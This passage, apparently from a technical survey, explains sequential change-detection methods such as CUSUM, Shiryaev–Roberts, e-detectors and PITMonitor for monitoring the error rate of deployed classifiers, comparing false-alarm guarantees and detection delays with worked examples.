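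Ewan Page's CUSUM procedure of 1954 uses the largest of these products over all starting points *j*. Computing it does not require storing the past. For each earlier starting point, the new product is the old one multiplied by *L*_*t*. The only additional starting point is *t* itself, and its product is just *L*_*t*. The largest product is therefore

*C*_*t* = *L*_*t* × max(*C*_*t*−1, 1), with *C*_0 = 0.

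The name, short for "cumulative sum", refers to the logarithm of this score, which is a running sum of the factors' logarithms that restarts from zero whenever it is negative.

The Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, which Albert Shiryaev and S. W. Roberts developed in the 1960s, adds the products instead of taking the largest. Every old product again gains the factor *L*_*t*, and the new starting point contributes *L*_*t*, so the sum is

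*S*_*t* = *L*_*t* × (*S*_*t*−1 + 1), with *S*_0 = 0.

In gambling terms, the Shiryaev–Roberts player receives one unit of money before every part and bets with everything accumulated so far. The CUSUM player receives a new unit only when their capital has fallen below 1, and the new unit replaces that capital.

Here are both scores for eight parts, with errors on the fifth, seventh and eighth:

| Part | Loss | *L* | CUSUM score *C* | Shiryaev–Roberts score *S* |
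|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.889 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.889 | 0.89 | 1.68 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.889 | 0.89 | 2.38 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.889 | 0.89 | 3.01 |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 2.00 | 8.01 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.889 | 1.78 | 8.01 |
| 7 | 1 | 2 | 3.56 | 18.02 |
| 8 | 1 | 2 | 7.11 | 38.04 |

The four correct answers at the start barely reduce the CUSUM player's score, which never falls below 0.89. The final score of 7.11 is the product of the last four factors, which makes part 5 the most likely beginning of the change. A wealth process that started at part 1 would stand at 4.44. The Shiryaev–Roberts score of 38.04 is the sum of the products from all eight starting points. With an alarm threshold of 20, Shiryaev–Roberts would raise an alarm at part 8, while CUSUM would not have raised one yet. But a threshold of 20 only guarantees an average run length of 20 parts, so a factory would set it far higher.

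### What the optimality theorems assume

Lorden showed that, as the required run length grows, no procedure can have a worst-case delay much below ln(1/*δ*) divided by the average logarithm of *L*_*t* after the change. He also showed that CUSUM comes close to this limit. George Moustakides proved in 1986 that CUSUM is exactly optimal, meaning that no procedure with the same average run length has a smaller worst-case delay by Lorden's criterion. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) summarises these results and adds that the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure is not exactly optimal in this sense but has strong guarantees for long run lengths.

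For a jump from 10% to 20%, the average logarithm is 0.044, which is the growth rate of the Kelly stake. The limit is about 156 parts for a run length of 1,000 and 207 parts for a run length of 10,000.

The theorems assume that observations are independent and that the operator knows both distributions exactly. They also need a threshold that gives exactly the required run length, which the operator can calculate or simulate only if the healthy distribution is known. For a deployed classifier, knowing the healthy distribution is valuable but risky to rely on. If the operator could be sure that the healthy risk is 5%, each error would contribute a factor of 4 and each correct answer a factor of 0.84, and the limit for detecting a risk of 20% would fall from 156 parts to 49. But suppose a benign shift raises the risk to 8%, which the operator tolerates. The expected factor is then 0.08 × 4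 + 0.92 × 0.84, or about 1.09, so the bet favours the gambler and the guaranteed run length no longer applies. Designing the test around the 10% target makes detection somewhat slower, but the guarantee then covers every risk up to the target.

### Starting a new test at every step

Lorden also found a way to turn any sequential test into a change detector. Before each part, the operator starts a new test that uses only the data from that part onwards. Each test has a probability of at most *δ* of ever rejecting when the classifier is healthy. The operator raises an alarm as soon as any test rejects, which makes the average run length at least 1/*δ*.

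The conversion also limits the delay. One of the tests starts immediately after the failure, so it uses only post-failure data. If the errors after the failure are independent, the worst-case delay is at most the average time that this test needs. For a test that bets the Kelly stake against a risk of 20% and has a threshold of 1,000, that average is between 156 and 171 parts. The upper figure allows for an overshoot by a factor of 2. The general formula of Shin and colleagues, which does not use the limit on the overshoot, gives 210 parts.

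With betting tests, keeping thousands of tests running takes one multiplication per part. The test that started at part *j* rejects when its product *L*_*j* × … × *L*_*t* reaches 1/*δ*. The first rejection comes when the largest product, which is the CUSUM score, reaches 1/*δ*, so Lorden's conversion of a betting test is CUSUM with a threshold of 1/*δ*. CUSUM uses the tests less efficiently than it could, because each one has to reach the threshold alone. The Shiryaev–Roberts score adds the products together, so it can cross the same threshold while every product is still below it, as happened at part 8.

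### E-detectors

Shin and colleagues replaced the likelihood ratio with a bet, which removed the need to know the distributions. In both recursions, *L*_*t* can be any non-negative factor whose expected value, given the past, is at most 1 while the process is healthy. The betting factor 1 + *λ*_*t*(*z*_*t* − *ε*) meets this condition whenever the current risk is at or below the target.

They call a non-negative score an e-detector if its expected value at any stopping time is at most the expected number of steps up to that time, as long as no change has occurred. For the Shiryaev–Roberts player, this means that the expected total capital never exceeds the expected amount of money received. The proof takes one line. Given the past,

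E[ *S*_*t* | past ] = (*S*_*t*−1 + 1) × E[ *L*_*t* | past ] ≤ *S*_*t*−1 + 1,

so the score minus the number of parts is a supermartingale.

To bound the run length, let the operator raise an alarm at the first part *N* where *S* reaches 1/*δ*, and consider the score at part *N* or at some fixed part *n*, whichever comes first. The score is at least 1/*δ* if the alarm has come by part *n*, and it is never negative. Combining this with the property above gives

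(1/*δ*) × P(*N* ≤ *n*) ≤ E[ min(*N*, *n*) ].

As *n* grows, the right-hand side approaches the average run length. If a false alarm is certain to happen eventually, the left-hand side approaches 1/*δ*, so the average run length is at least 1/*δ*. Otherwise, *N* is infinite with positive probability, so the average run length is infinite. The CUSUM score is never larger than *S*, so it can't reach the threshold before *S* does, and the bound holds for it too.

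The same inequality rules out the random monitor described above. The minimum of *N* and *n* is at most *n*, so the probability of a false alarm within the first *n* healthy parts is at most *n* × *δ*, which is the condition Cao uses. With *δ* = 0.001, the probability of a false alarm in the first 100 parts is at most 10%.

Lorden's conversion is a special case. We can treat each test as an account that is worth 0 until the test rejects and 1/*δ* afterwards. Each account's expected value is at most 1, so the sum of the accounts is an e-detector. Unlike Lorden's proof, the argument of Shin and colleagues does not require the data to be independent and identically distributed or the test to be the same at every start.

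The bound of 1/*δ* is for the worst-case healthy stream, and the run length can be much longer. For example, CUSUM might use the factors 2 and 8/9 and a threshold of 1,000. If the risk never exceeds 5%, the factor raised to the power 2.57 has an expected value just below 1. The proof therefore applies to the score raised to the same power, which has to reach 1,000<sup>2.57</sup>. The average run length is more than 50 million parts, compared with a guaranteed 1,000 at a risk of 10%.

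### Choosing the procedure and the stake

At the same threshold, Shiryaev–Roberts never raises its alarm later than CUSUM. An operator who knows the healthy distribution can lower the CUSUM threshold until its run length is exactly 1/*δ*, but operators of deployed models rarely know it. Shin and colleagues therefore recommend Shiryaev–Roberts with a threshold of 1/*δ* when the healthy data may vary. Shiryaev–Roberts needs a sensible stake. With a stake of zero, every factor is 1, so the score counts the parts and the monitor raises an alarm at part 1,000 whatever the losses are, whereas CUSUM never raises one.

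The aGRAPA rule is poorly suited to these recursions because restarting the capital does not restart the average of past losses that sets the stake, so a long healthy period would still delay detection. Each account could compute its stake from the losses since it started, but the accounts would then have different factors, so the operator would have to update them one by one.

Shin and colleagues instead average several e-detectors with different constant stakes, and the average is also an e-detector. With equal weights on the three Kelly stakes for risks of 15%, 20% and 30%, the average reaches 1,000 by the time any one score reaches 3,000. To first order, this takes at most about 654, 180 and 52 parts after a change to those risks, compared with 565, 156 and 45 for an operator who knew the new risk in advance. The maximum of the scores is not generally a valid e-detector. If the operator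 has no idea how large the change will be, the method can add smaller stakes as data arrive, and the computation per step then grows only logarithmically with time.

In a simulation test of the method, the probability of a 1 rose from 0.5 to 0.6 after 0, 100, 200, 300, 400 or 500 observations. The required run length was 500, and there were 5,000 repetitions. CUSUM, given both values and an exact threshold, had a largest average delay of 91.3 observations. The corresponding delay was 123.7 for a widely used alternative that estimates the new value from the data, although it also had an exact threshold. The Shiryaev–Roberts e-detector was given only the range 0.51 to 0.99 for the new value and used the plain threshold of 1/*δ*. It performed well overall and was faster than the fully informed CUSUM when the change came late.

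That last result is partly due to the design. The healthy value was exactly at the limit, where the Shiryaev–Roberts score rises by one per step on average, so the score had already risen much of the way to the threshold before a late change occurred. The monitor would not have this head start with a classifier whose healthy risk is 5% and whose target is 10%.

Shin and colleagues also applied e-detectors to the results of the Cleveland Cavaliers, a basketball team, from 2010 to 2018. They defined the healthy state as a chance of winning of at most 49%, given all earlier games, and required a run length of 1,000 games, or about 12 seasons. The monitor detected an improvement during the 2014–15 season, after the star player LeBron James had returned. When they monitored the points difference in each game, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, instead of the result, Shiryaev–Roberts raised its alarm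 in March 2015 and CUSUM in February 2016. Both used a threshold of 1,000, so the eleven-month difference comes from Shiryaev–Roberts pooling the evidence. The method did not require a model of the team's healthy results, which would have been hard to defend because the team's form varied with injuries and opponents.

### Change detection with confidence sequences

All of these procedures need a boundary between healthy and failed. *Reducing sequential change detection to sequential estimation* (Shekhar and Ramdas, 2023) shows how to detect a change without one. At every step, the operator starts a new confidence sequence for the average loss, using only the data from that step onwards, and raises an alarm when no single value lies in all the running intervals. For example, if the intervals that began in January place the risk between 4% and 6%, and those that began in March place it between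 9% and 14%, no constant risk fits both.

If each sequence has a probability of at most *δ* of ever missing the true value, the average run length is again at least 1/*δ*. While nothing changes, the intervals all have the true value in common unless a sequence has missed it, so a false alarm requires at least one miss. Each sequence therefore acts as one of Lorden's tests, and the e-detector proof applies.

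Their earlier method, in *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences*, ran one confidence sequence forwards in time and started a new one backwards from every observation. It guaranteed a run length of only 1/(2*δ*) − 3/2, or 498.5 at *δ* = 0.001, and it typically needed independent data because the supermartingale argument had to work in both directions. The newer method raises the guarantee to 1,000 at the same *δ*, keeps the same bound on the delay and allows dependent data before the change.

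Without a known boundary, the monitor first has to learn what is normal. The bound on the delay requires a healthy period long enough to make the oldest interval narrower than the change. For losses between 0 and 1, Shekhar and Ramdas prove their sharper bound for healthy periods of at least

64 × ln(64/(Δ²*δ*)) / Δ²

observations, where Δ is the size of the change. A rise of ten percentage points with *δ* = 0.001 would require about 100,000 healthy parts. The constants come from a cautious proof, and the method may well work with fewer, but the theorem gives little reassurance to an operator whose classifier fails in its first month. The requirement disappears if the operator specifies the healthy range in advance.

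For a risk monitor, the operator would specify 0 to 10% as the healthy range and raise an alarm when no value in that range lies in all the intervals. With two-sided intervals, a rise in risk from 2% to 8% would still eventually cause an unwanted alarm, because the old and new intervals would stop overlapping even though both risks are acceptable. Using only lower confidence bounds avoids this, because the alarm then requires some lower bound to exceed 10%. With bounds derived from betting, this rule is the same as CUSUM with a threshold of 1/*δ*, so the confidence sequences add nothing to the simpler recursion here. They have an advantage when the operator cannot say in advance which values are healthy. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) extends e-detectors to the same setting, with unknown distributions before and after the change.

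### Learning what to monitor

A risk monitor needs a loss for each output, but there may be no agreed loss for a system that writes text, and the operator may only want to know whether the system's inputs or outputs have changed. A monitor that tracks one chosen feature, such as the length of the text, may miss an unexpected change, while one that uses a very general measure of difference is slow to detect any particular change. In *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) let the gambler learn what to bet on from the stream.

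Before each new observation *X*_*t*, the gambler chooses a function *f*_*t* that should give high values after the change and low values before it. The choice may depend on all earlier observations in any way. The payoff is the value of *f*_*t* at the new observation minus its expected value on healthy data. If that expected value were known, the bet would be fair while nothing had changed, and the Shiryaev–Roberts recursion would guarantee the run length. Since it is unknown, Zhou and colleagues estimate it from a calibration set of *m* healthy examples *Z*_1 to *Z*_*m*. The score is

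*M*_*t* = (*M*_*t*−1 + 1) × (1 + *λ*(*f*_*t*(*X*_*t*) − average of *f*_*t*(*Z*_*i*))),

with a constant stake of 0.5 in the experiments.

The gambler looks for the past point that best divides the stream into two different parts, then trains a classifier to tell observations before that point from those after it. The classifier's output for the next observation is *f*_*t*. Before a real change, the division is arbitrary and the classifier learns nothing useful. After a change, the classifier gets better at recognising new data as they arrive, and the gambler's wealth begins to grow.

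Zhou and colleagues compare several ways of describing an observation to the classifier. One uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network assigns to a text or an image. Another uses answers to yes-or-no questions. To produce the questions, a language model first extracts key phrases from each observation, and a clustering program groups the phrases into topics. The language model then writes questions based on the topics whose frequency has changed most, such as whether a restaurant review mentions the atmosphere, and answers each question for every observation. A combined monitor averages the scores of the embedding and question methods, which preserves the guarantee.

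#### What the run-length guarantee requires

The theorem states that the average run length is at least 1/*δ* in the limit of a large calibration set. The observations must be independent, and the functions must be bounded and not too complex as a class. The gambler must not use the calibration set to choose the functions, because a classifier fitted to chance patterns in that set could win money even when nothing has changed. The proof also assumes that very long waits contribute little to the average run length.

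Zhou and colleagues tried calibration sets of 10, 30, 100 and 1,000 examples in simulations with 2,000 unchanged streams per setting. The average run length exceeded the required one in nearly every setting; the exception was 10 examples with a required run length of 10,000. They therefore used 30 examples in all their experiments.

These averages are taken over many calibration sets, but an operator has only one. In one of the simulations, *f* was a fixed score with a standard deviation of 0.22, so the average of 30 examples has a standard error of 0.041. If an operator's calibration average is too low by that amount, every bet has a positive expected return, and the expected score reaches 300 after about 96 observations instead of 300. An error in the other direction makes false alarms much rarer, so the two errors can cancel out in the average over calibration sets. An operator who has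 more than 30 healthy examples should use them.

#### Restaurant reviews, birds and medical notes

In the first experiment, the share of restaurant reviews that mention the atmosphere rose from 52% to 88% after 50 reviews. The question-based monitor, which usually arrived at a question about the atmosphere, detected the change faster than the other practical methods. It was only slightly slower than a reference monitor with access to the true difference between old and new reviews. A fixed monitor that received a description of the coming change did surprisingly badly, because a sentence about atmosphere poorly predicts how the embeddings of real reviews will shift.

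The same methods then monitored streams of seabird photographs. In one set of streams, the share of birds with yellow bills rose from 17% to 64%, and in another, the share with white crowns rose from 30% to 95%. In both sets, the combined monitor detected the change fastest and the question-based monitor was second. For the white crowns, all the learning monitors were much faster than the fixed ones.

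The third experiment used notes from a rheumatology department at the University of California, San Francisco, where an AI system drafts the notes and clinicians correct them. Each observation was the set of corrections to one draft. The supplier updated the system in February 2026, and the streams combined notes from the 60 days before and after. The embedding and combined monitors were fastest, probably because the update changed the structure of the whole draft rather than one feature. The question-based monitor was slower but gave the hospital's staff results they could act on. Across 18 streams, it ended with 72 questions, 46 of which concerned unnecessary content or its removal. On average, the answer to those 46 was yes for 79% of notes before the change and 60% after it.

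The three experiments support the claim that learning what to monitor shortens the delay, at least against the fixed monitors in the comparison. They provide weaker evidence about false alarms in the question-based monitor. Zhou and colleagues ran only the other learning monitors on unchanged streams, and they infer that the result carries over to this one because it uses the same bets and calibration procedure. They also ran it on only 30 streams per setting to save money, since the median cost of a stream was between $1.64 and $13.59. In a long deployment, the supplier of the language model that answers the questions may replace it without notice. The answers for new observations would then differ from those for the calibration set, and the monitor could raise an alarm even though the monitored system had not changed.

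The shift in the medical notes was apparently benign. The clinicians reported that the update had improved the notes, and the falling share of corrections for unnecessary content is consistent with their report. The monitor does not determine whether a shift is benign, but the learned questions help someone judge this after the alarm.

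## Which false-alarm rate to control, and what it costs in delay

The operator of the parts classifier could promise that the monitor has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm. A single wealth process gives this lifetime bound. The operator could instead promise that at least 10,000 healthy parts will pass, on average, before a false alarm. Change-point detection gives this guarantee on the average run length. The lifetime bound is much stronger. Tartakovsky notes in *Asymptotic Optimality in Bayesian Change-Point Detection Problems* that any lifetime bound below 100% makes the average run length infinite, because some healthy streams never produce an alarm. A monitor with a finite average run length is therefore certain to raise a false alarm eventually.

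### What a threshold of 20 guarantees

For a single wealth process, an alarm threshold of 20 limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm to 5%. For CUSUM, the same threshold guarantees only an average run length of at least 20 parts before a false alarm. Both methods use the same bets, but the single process starts with one unit of money that is never replaced, while CUSUM gets a new unit whenever its capital falls below 1.

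With a stake of 10/9, an error doubles the capital, so five errors in a row always lift the CUSUM score above 20. At a risk of 5%, the probability that five given parts are all errors is about three in ten million, but such a run is certain to happen eventually in an endless stream. A single process that has shrunk to a billionth of its starting capital would need 35 errors in a row to pass 20.

Both guarantees hold even if the risk is exactly 10%. If the risk never exceeds 5%, the earlier argument with the power of 2.57 improves both figures. With a threshold of 20, CUSUM then has an average run length of at least 2,200 parts, and the single process has a lifetime false-alarm probability of at most 0.05%.

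The operator can compare the guarantees directly over a limited period. With a CUSUM threshold of 10,000, the probability of a false alarm within the first *n* healthy parts is at most *n*/10,000. This bound is 5% for the first 500 parts and 50% for the first 5,000, and it reaches 100% at 10,000 parts, where it is no longer informative. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) defines the false-alarm rate as the reciprocal of the run length, so if this CUSUM restarts after each alarm, it could raise about a hundred false alarms over a million parts while the model's risk stays at exactly 10%.

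### A failure after 1,000 healthy parts

Suppose the classifier's risk is 5% for 1,000 parts and then jumps to 20%, with the target still at 10%. The delays below are first-order estimates that replace random sums with their expected values and ignore the overshoot.

With a constant stake of 10/9, each part changes the logarithm of the wealth on average by

0.05 × ln 2 + 0.95 × ln(8/9) = −0.0772 before the failure, and

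0.20 × ln 2 + 0.80 × ln(8/9) = +0.0444 after it.

After 1,000 healthy parts, the logarithm of the wealth is −77.2, so the wealth is about 3 × 10⁻³⁴. For the wealth to reach 20, its logarithm has to rise by 77.2 + ln 20 = 80.2, which takes about 1,807 parts at 0.0444 per part. About 1,740 of those parts only recover the wealth lost during the healthy period, and the other 67 raise it from 1 to 20.

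The adaptive aGRAPA stake avoids these losses, since it is zero while the average loss is at or below the target. But the average covers the whole history. After *n* further parts it is

(50 + 0.2*n*) / (1,000 + *n*),

which reaches 0.10 at *n* = 500. The gambler does not bet until then. The first stakes are tiny because the average barely exceeds the target, and the wealth needs roughly another 340 parts to reach 20.

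CUSUM's score is close to 1 when the failure begins, however long the classifier has been healthy. With a threshold of 10,000, raising an alarm then takes ln(10,000)/0.0444, or about 207 parts.

A gambler can also keep the 5% lifetime bound and still have fresh capital when the failure comes by dividing the starting unit among accounts that begin betting at different parts. The account for part *j* receives 1/(*j*(*j* + 1)) of the unit. These shares add up to 1 because each equals 1/*j* − 1/(*j* + 1) and neighbouring terms cancel. The account that starts with the first bad part, number 1,001, holds about a millionth of the unit. To bring the total to 20 on its own, it must grow by a factor of 20 × 1,001 × 1,002, or about 20 million. This takes 16.8/0.0444, or about 379 parts.

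The age of the classifier affects these delays very differently:

| Healthy parts before the failure | One process, stake 10/9, threshold 20 | Adaptive stake: wait before the first bet | CUSUM, threshold 10,000 | Capital spread over start times, threshold 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,807 | 500 | 207 | 379 |
| 10,000 | 17,462 | 5,000 | 207 | 482 |
| 100,000 | 174,012 | 50,000 | 207 | 586 |

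CUSUM is fastest, but its false-alarm guarantee is weaker. Among the methods with a 5% lifetime bound, spreading the capital is much faster than the alternatives once the classifier has been healthy for a while. A single process would be faster only if the failure came almost immediately. All three fixed-stake calculations assume that the gambler bets the Kelly stake for a risk of 20%. An operator who does not know the new risk can divide each account among three stakes, which adds at most ln 3/0.0444, or about 25 parts, to the delay.

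### The delay bound for a single process

Timans and colleagues also derive a delay that grows with the time of the change. In their Proposition 4.5, the risk is within the target up to step *T* and exceeds it by a fixed amount *μ* afterwards. The stake *λ* is constant. They state that the worst-case delay is of order

(ln(1/*δ*) + *T*) / (*λμ*).

The derivation again approximates the logarithm of each factor by *λ*(*z* − *ε*). In the worst case the classifier makes no errors before the change, so the logarithm of the wealth falls by *λε* per step, and afterwards it rises by *λμ* per step. Setting the total equal to ln(1/*δ*) gives a delay of

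ln(1/*δ*) / (*λμ*) + *Tε*/*μ*.

The stake cancels out of the second term, so a larger stake does not shorten the part of the delay caused by the healthy period. The published expression wrongly implies that it does, because it omits the factor *λε* in front of *T*.

In the example, the derived formula gives a delay of 27 + 1,000 = 1,027 parts for a classifier that made no errors before the failure. The exact growth rates give 2,720 parts in that case, and 1,807 for a healthy risk of 5%. The formula underestimates the delay because the approximation leaves out the penalty for variability. The proposition is correct that the delay grows linearly in *T*, but it is not accurate enough for an operator to calculate a delay from it.

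A smaller constant stake shortens the delay somewhat. The best one for this example is about 0.2, with a delay of roughly 820 parts. No constant stake can bring the delay below 500 parts, because ln(1 + *x*) is never greater than *x*, which keeps the wealth from rising above 1 until the total number of errors exceeds what the target allows. The 1,000 healthy parts contain 50 fewer errors than the target allows, and the bad parts add one excess error in every ten, so it takes 500 bad parts to cancel the shortfall. The running risk passes 10% at the same moment, so the same wait delays a test of the average risk.

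Timans and colleagues suggest shortening the delay with a sliding window that keeps only the most recent observations. If the window covers the last 200 parts, its average reaches 10% about 67 parts after the failure instead of 500. They warn that a window raises the chance of false alarms. If the window only sets the stake, Ville's inequality still applies, because the stake still depends only on past data. If the operator also drops old factors from the wealth itself, the gambler's old losses no longer count and the lifetime bound no longer holds.

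### Why the capital can be spread over start times

The division into accounts looks expensive to compute, but it needs only one multiplication per part. Let *w*_*t* be the share for part *t* and *L*_*t* the betting factor. The total in all accounts that have started is

*M*_*t* = *L*_*t* × (*M*_*t*−1 + *w*_*t*), with *M*_0 = 0.

This is the Shiryaev–Roberts recursion with an income of *w*_*t* in place of one unit per part. The total income over all time is one unit, so the process can support a bound on the probability of ever raising a false alarm.

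Farran proves the lifetime bound for a monitor called PITMonitor by adding the money in the accounts to a reserve of money that has not yet gone into any account. After part *t*, the reserve is 1/(*t* + 1). The total starts at 1. Moving money from the reserve into an account does not change the total, and while the claim is true no bet increases it on average. The total is therefore a supermartingale, and by Ville's inequality it has a probability of at most 5% of ever reaching 20.

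Tartakovsky derives the same process by treating the shares as prior probabilities for the time of the change. The bound holds for any shares, but they determine which failures the monitor detects quickly. The shares 1/(*j*(*j* + 1)) put half the capital on a failure at the first part and 99.9% on the first 999 parts, which few operators would consider realistic.

An operator who plans to retire the classifier after 10,000 parts can instead give each part an equal share. An account then has to grow by a factor of 200,000, which takes about 275 parts regardless of when the failure occurs. Over those 10,000 parts, the monitor is the same as Shiryaev–Roberts with a threshold of 200,000. The distinction between the two guarantees matters only if the stream has no known end.

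Tartakovsky also proves that, as the lifetime bound approaches zero, this process has the shortest average delay to first order among all monitors with the same bound. The average is over the prior for the time of the change. In the limit, the amount the small shares add becomes negligible compared with ln(1/*δ*), but at a level of 5% it accounts for 311 of the 379 parts.

### Why a lifetime bound makes old monitors slow

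Better shares cannot eliminate the growth in delay. If 100,000 healthy parts are divided into 500 blocks of 200, the first false alarm can fall in only one block. For any monitor with a 5% lifetime bound, the blocks' probabilities of containing that alarm therefore add up to at most 5%, so at least one block has a probability of 0.01% or less. If the classifier fails at the start of that block, the monitor should raise an alarm only on evidence that would occur by chance in about one in 10,000 healthy blocks. Collecting that evidence takes about ln 10,000/0.0444, or 207 parts. A stream ten times as long divides the 5% among ten times as many blocks, which adds another 52 parts to the delay.

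*A Note on Online Change Point Detection* (2020) finds the same dependence in its upper bounds on the delay. When the monitor limits the false-alarm probability to *α*, the delay grows with log(Δ/*α*), where Δ is the number of observations before the change. When it guarantees a run length of *γ*, the delay grows with log *γ*, regardless of the stream's age. With shares of 1/(*j*(*j* + 1)), the delay grows with twice the logarithm of the age. Shares that shrink more slowly, roughly like 1/(*j* ln² *j*), bring the delay closer to the minimum.

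A delay that grows without limit has no finite worst case. Tartakovsky therefore concludes that an operator who insists on a lifetime bound cannot minimise the worst-case delay, only the average delay over likely change times. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) attributes the problem to the alarm threshold, which has risen high by the time a late change occurs.

### PITMonitor

Farran's PITMonitor applies the start-time accounts to models that predict a probability distribution instead of a single value. For each outcome, it computes the probability the model gave to values at or below the one that occurred. If the predictions are calibrated, these numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. PITMonitor tests whether their distribution stays the same, so a model whose calibration is poor but stable raises no alarm.

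The monitor ranks each new number among all earlier ones to get a p-value, as conformal tests do, and sorts the p-values into 100 bins. It then multiplies the gambler's money by 100 times the share of earlier p-values that fell in the same bin as the new one. If that share is 3%, the money triples. Each bin starts with one imaginary p-value so that the money is never multiplied by zero.

Farran tested it on 10,000 simulated streams, each with 2,500 samples before the change, at a false-alarm level of 5%. An account that starts at the change has to grow about 125-million-fold to raise the alarm by itself. The mean delay was still 77 samples after an abrupt change and 189 after a gradual one, and 3.8% of streams had a false alarm. ADWIN, the drift detector with an adjustable window, took 27 samples in both cases and raised false alarms on 0.9% of streams. On this evidence ADWIN is better, but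 its 0.9% applies to 2,500 healthy samples, and it has no bound for a longer stream.

The accounts solve only part of the problem of late changes. Their bets all come from the same histogram, which reflects mostly healthy data after a long healthy period and so adapts slowly. The p-values also become less informative over time, as in other conformal tests. Farran warns that the wealth may then grow too slowly to raise an alarm before the signal fades, and suggests using fewer bins or resetting the histogram periodically. A reset does not affect the lifetime bound because it changes only future bets.

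### A reserve for new accounts

*Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* keeps the reserve but opens accounts less often. A certificate here is a function of a system's state whose expected value must decrease at each step, such as a robot's distance from its target. In one example, the robot starts 10 units from its target and crosses a hill between positions 7 and 3, where it is more likely to slip backwards. If the hill is steeper than modeled, the certificate fails only there, after holding for a long stretch. A gambler who had bet from the start might reach the hill with very little money.

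The monitor therefore funds a new account after every *q* observations, with shares proportional to 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on. The operator may use past data to choose the shares and funding times, as long as the shares never total more than one unit. The paper proves the lifetime bound for any such choice.

Opening fewer accounts gives each one a larger share of the capital. With *q* = 100, the account that opens after 1,000 parts in the parts example receives 0.5% of the capital instead of a millionth. If the failure comes just then, the alarm takes about 187 parts. If it comes between two openings, the older account has lost some money and the newer one starts late, but the delay is at most about 253 parts. Both delays are shorter than the 379 parts needed when an account opens at every part.

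The paper's own bound on the delay shows how starting capital matters. It assumes scores between −1 and 1 whose expected value is at least *s* during the violation, and an account that holds capital *ρ* when the violation begins and stakes *s*/2. The probability of an alarm within *N* observations is then at least 1 − *γ* if

*N* ≥ (8/*s*²) × ln(1/(*δργ*)).

The delay depends on capital only through its logarithm, so an account with a hundredth of the capital raises the alarm later by a fixed amount. The delay also depends on the square of the violation's strength.

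Fresh capital does little to shorten the delay if the stake still depends on outdated data. In a synthetic test where the violation began late, a monitor that weighted all retained scores equally had a median delay of 3,204 observations. Dividing the capital among five strategies that favoured recent scores to different degrees reduced the median to 668. When the violation was present throughout, the same division raised the median delay only slightly, from 2,126 observations to 2,183.

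### One process across model updates

Dubey and Huo, by contrast, never restart their wealth process, even when the operator replaces the model. The operator must select a new configuration before drawing the labelled questions that determine its allowance. The probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most *δ*_e + *δ*_cal, where *δ*_e is the level for the wealth process and *δ*_cal accounts for wrong allowances. For a total of 5%, they set both to 2.5%, so the alarm threshold is 40.

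Every calibration attempt must take a share of *δ*_cal, even if the operator discards its result. If an operator computed 100 independent allowances, each with a 5% chance of being wrong, the probability that at least one was wrong would be 99.4%. Dividing the 5% equally among them would reduce that probability to 4.9%.

The paper compares this process with CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts procedures that are given the miss rate after the change. Their thresholds were set by simulation to give 5% false alarms over 5,000 queries. When Dubey and Huo let unchanged streams run to 20,000 queries, these procedures raised false alarms on 19% to 27% of them, as one would expect of thresholds set for a shorter horizon, compared with 3.6% for the wealth process. However, the change-point procedures detected small violations more often. When the miss rate rose from 10% to 12.3%, they raised an alarm within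 5,000 queries on at least 91.7% of streams, compared with 60.3% for the wealth process. At miss rates of 14.6% or more, the methods detected violations about equally often.

These streams don't show the main weakness of a process that never restarts, because their miss rate before the change was exactly at the allowance. The gambler could therefore begin betting as soon as the change came. If the miss rate before the change had been 5%, the stake would stay at zero until the average loss rose to the allowance, as in the parts example.

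### Resetting the monitor

After a false alarm, the operator inspects the classifier, finds nothing wrong and restarts the monitor with one unit of wealth. Restarting does not weaken the lifetime bound. The second wealth process has at most a 5% chance of ever raising another false alarm, so the probability of two or more is at most 0.25%, and the expected number of false alarms over all time is at most 0.05 + 0.0025 + … = 0.053.

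Resets for other reasons do weaken the lifetime bound on false alarms. If the operator returned the wealth to 1 every week to keep the monitor sensitive, each week would bring a new false-alarm probability of up to 5%, and the probability of at least one false alarm in a year could reach 93%. Resetting whenever the wealth falls below 1 turns the process into CUSUM, which has no lifetime bound.

Dubey and Huo allow restarts at model updates if the operator divides *δ*_e among them. Suppose the total for the wealth processes is 5% and the shares are proportional to 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on. The process for the tenth configuration then needs a threshold of about 3,290 and would take about 182 parts to detect a risk of 20%. That is more than the 67 parts a first process needs, but far fewer than a process would need if it were not restarted and had to recover the wealth it lost under nine earlier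 models.

The same accounting applies to a correct alarm. Data collected before the operator repairs the model is not evidence about the repaired model, so the repaired model needs a new process with its own share of the false-alarm level.

### Many monitored models

If a factory monitors 50 classifiers and each monitor has an average run length of 10,000 parts, one of them raises a false alarm about every 200 parts. If each monitor instead has a 5% lifetime bound, the operator should expect up to 2.5 false alarms in total. A Bonferroni correction would raise the threshold of each wealth process from 20 to 1,000 and add about 88 parts to the delay for a risk of 20%.

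The share of alarms that are false often matters more than whether any are false. The expected value of this share is the false discovery rate. *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* (Dandapanthula and Ramdas, 2025) shows that no monitor with a finite average run length can bound this rate below 100% at every stopping time. If all 50 classifiers stay healthy and the operator waits for the first alarm before reporting, an alarm is certain to come eventually, and every alarm in the report will be false. This is true however long the average wait is.

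The error over patience is the worst-case ratio of the false discovery rate to the expected monitoring time. If it is at most *α*, the false discovery rate is at most *αB* for every stopping rule with an expected duration of at most *B*. An operator who accepts a false discovery rate of 10% and expects to monitor for 10,000 steps sets *α* to 0.00001. If no classifier changes, the average wait for the first alarm is then at least 100,000 steps.

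To meet this condition, the operator runs a Shiryaev–Roberts score for each of the *K* classifiers and reports the *k* highest, where *k* is the largest number for which all *k* scores reach

*K* / (*kα*).

Each false report among the *k* adds 1/*k* to the share of false discoveries. The threshold ensures that 1/*k* is at most *α*/*K* times that classifier's score. A healthy classifier's expected score is at most the expected number of steps, so summing over all *K* classifiers gives a false discovery rate of at most *α* times the expected number of steps.

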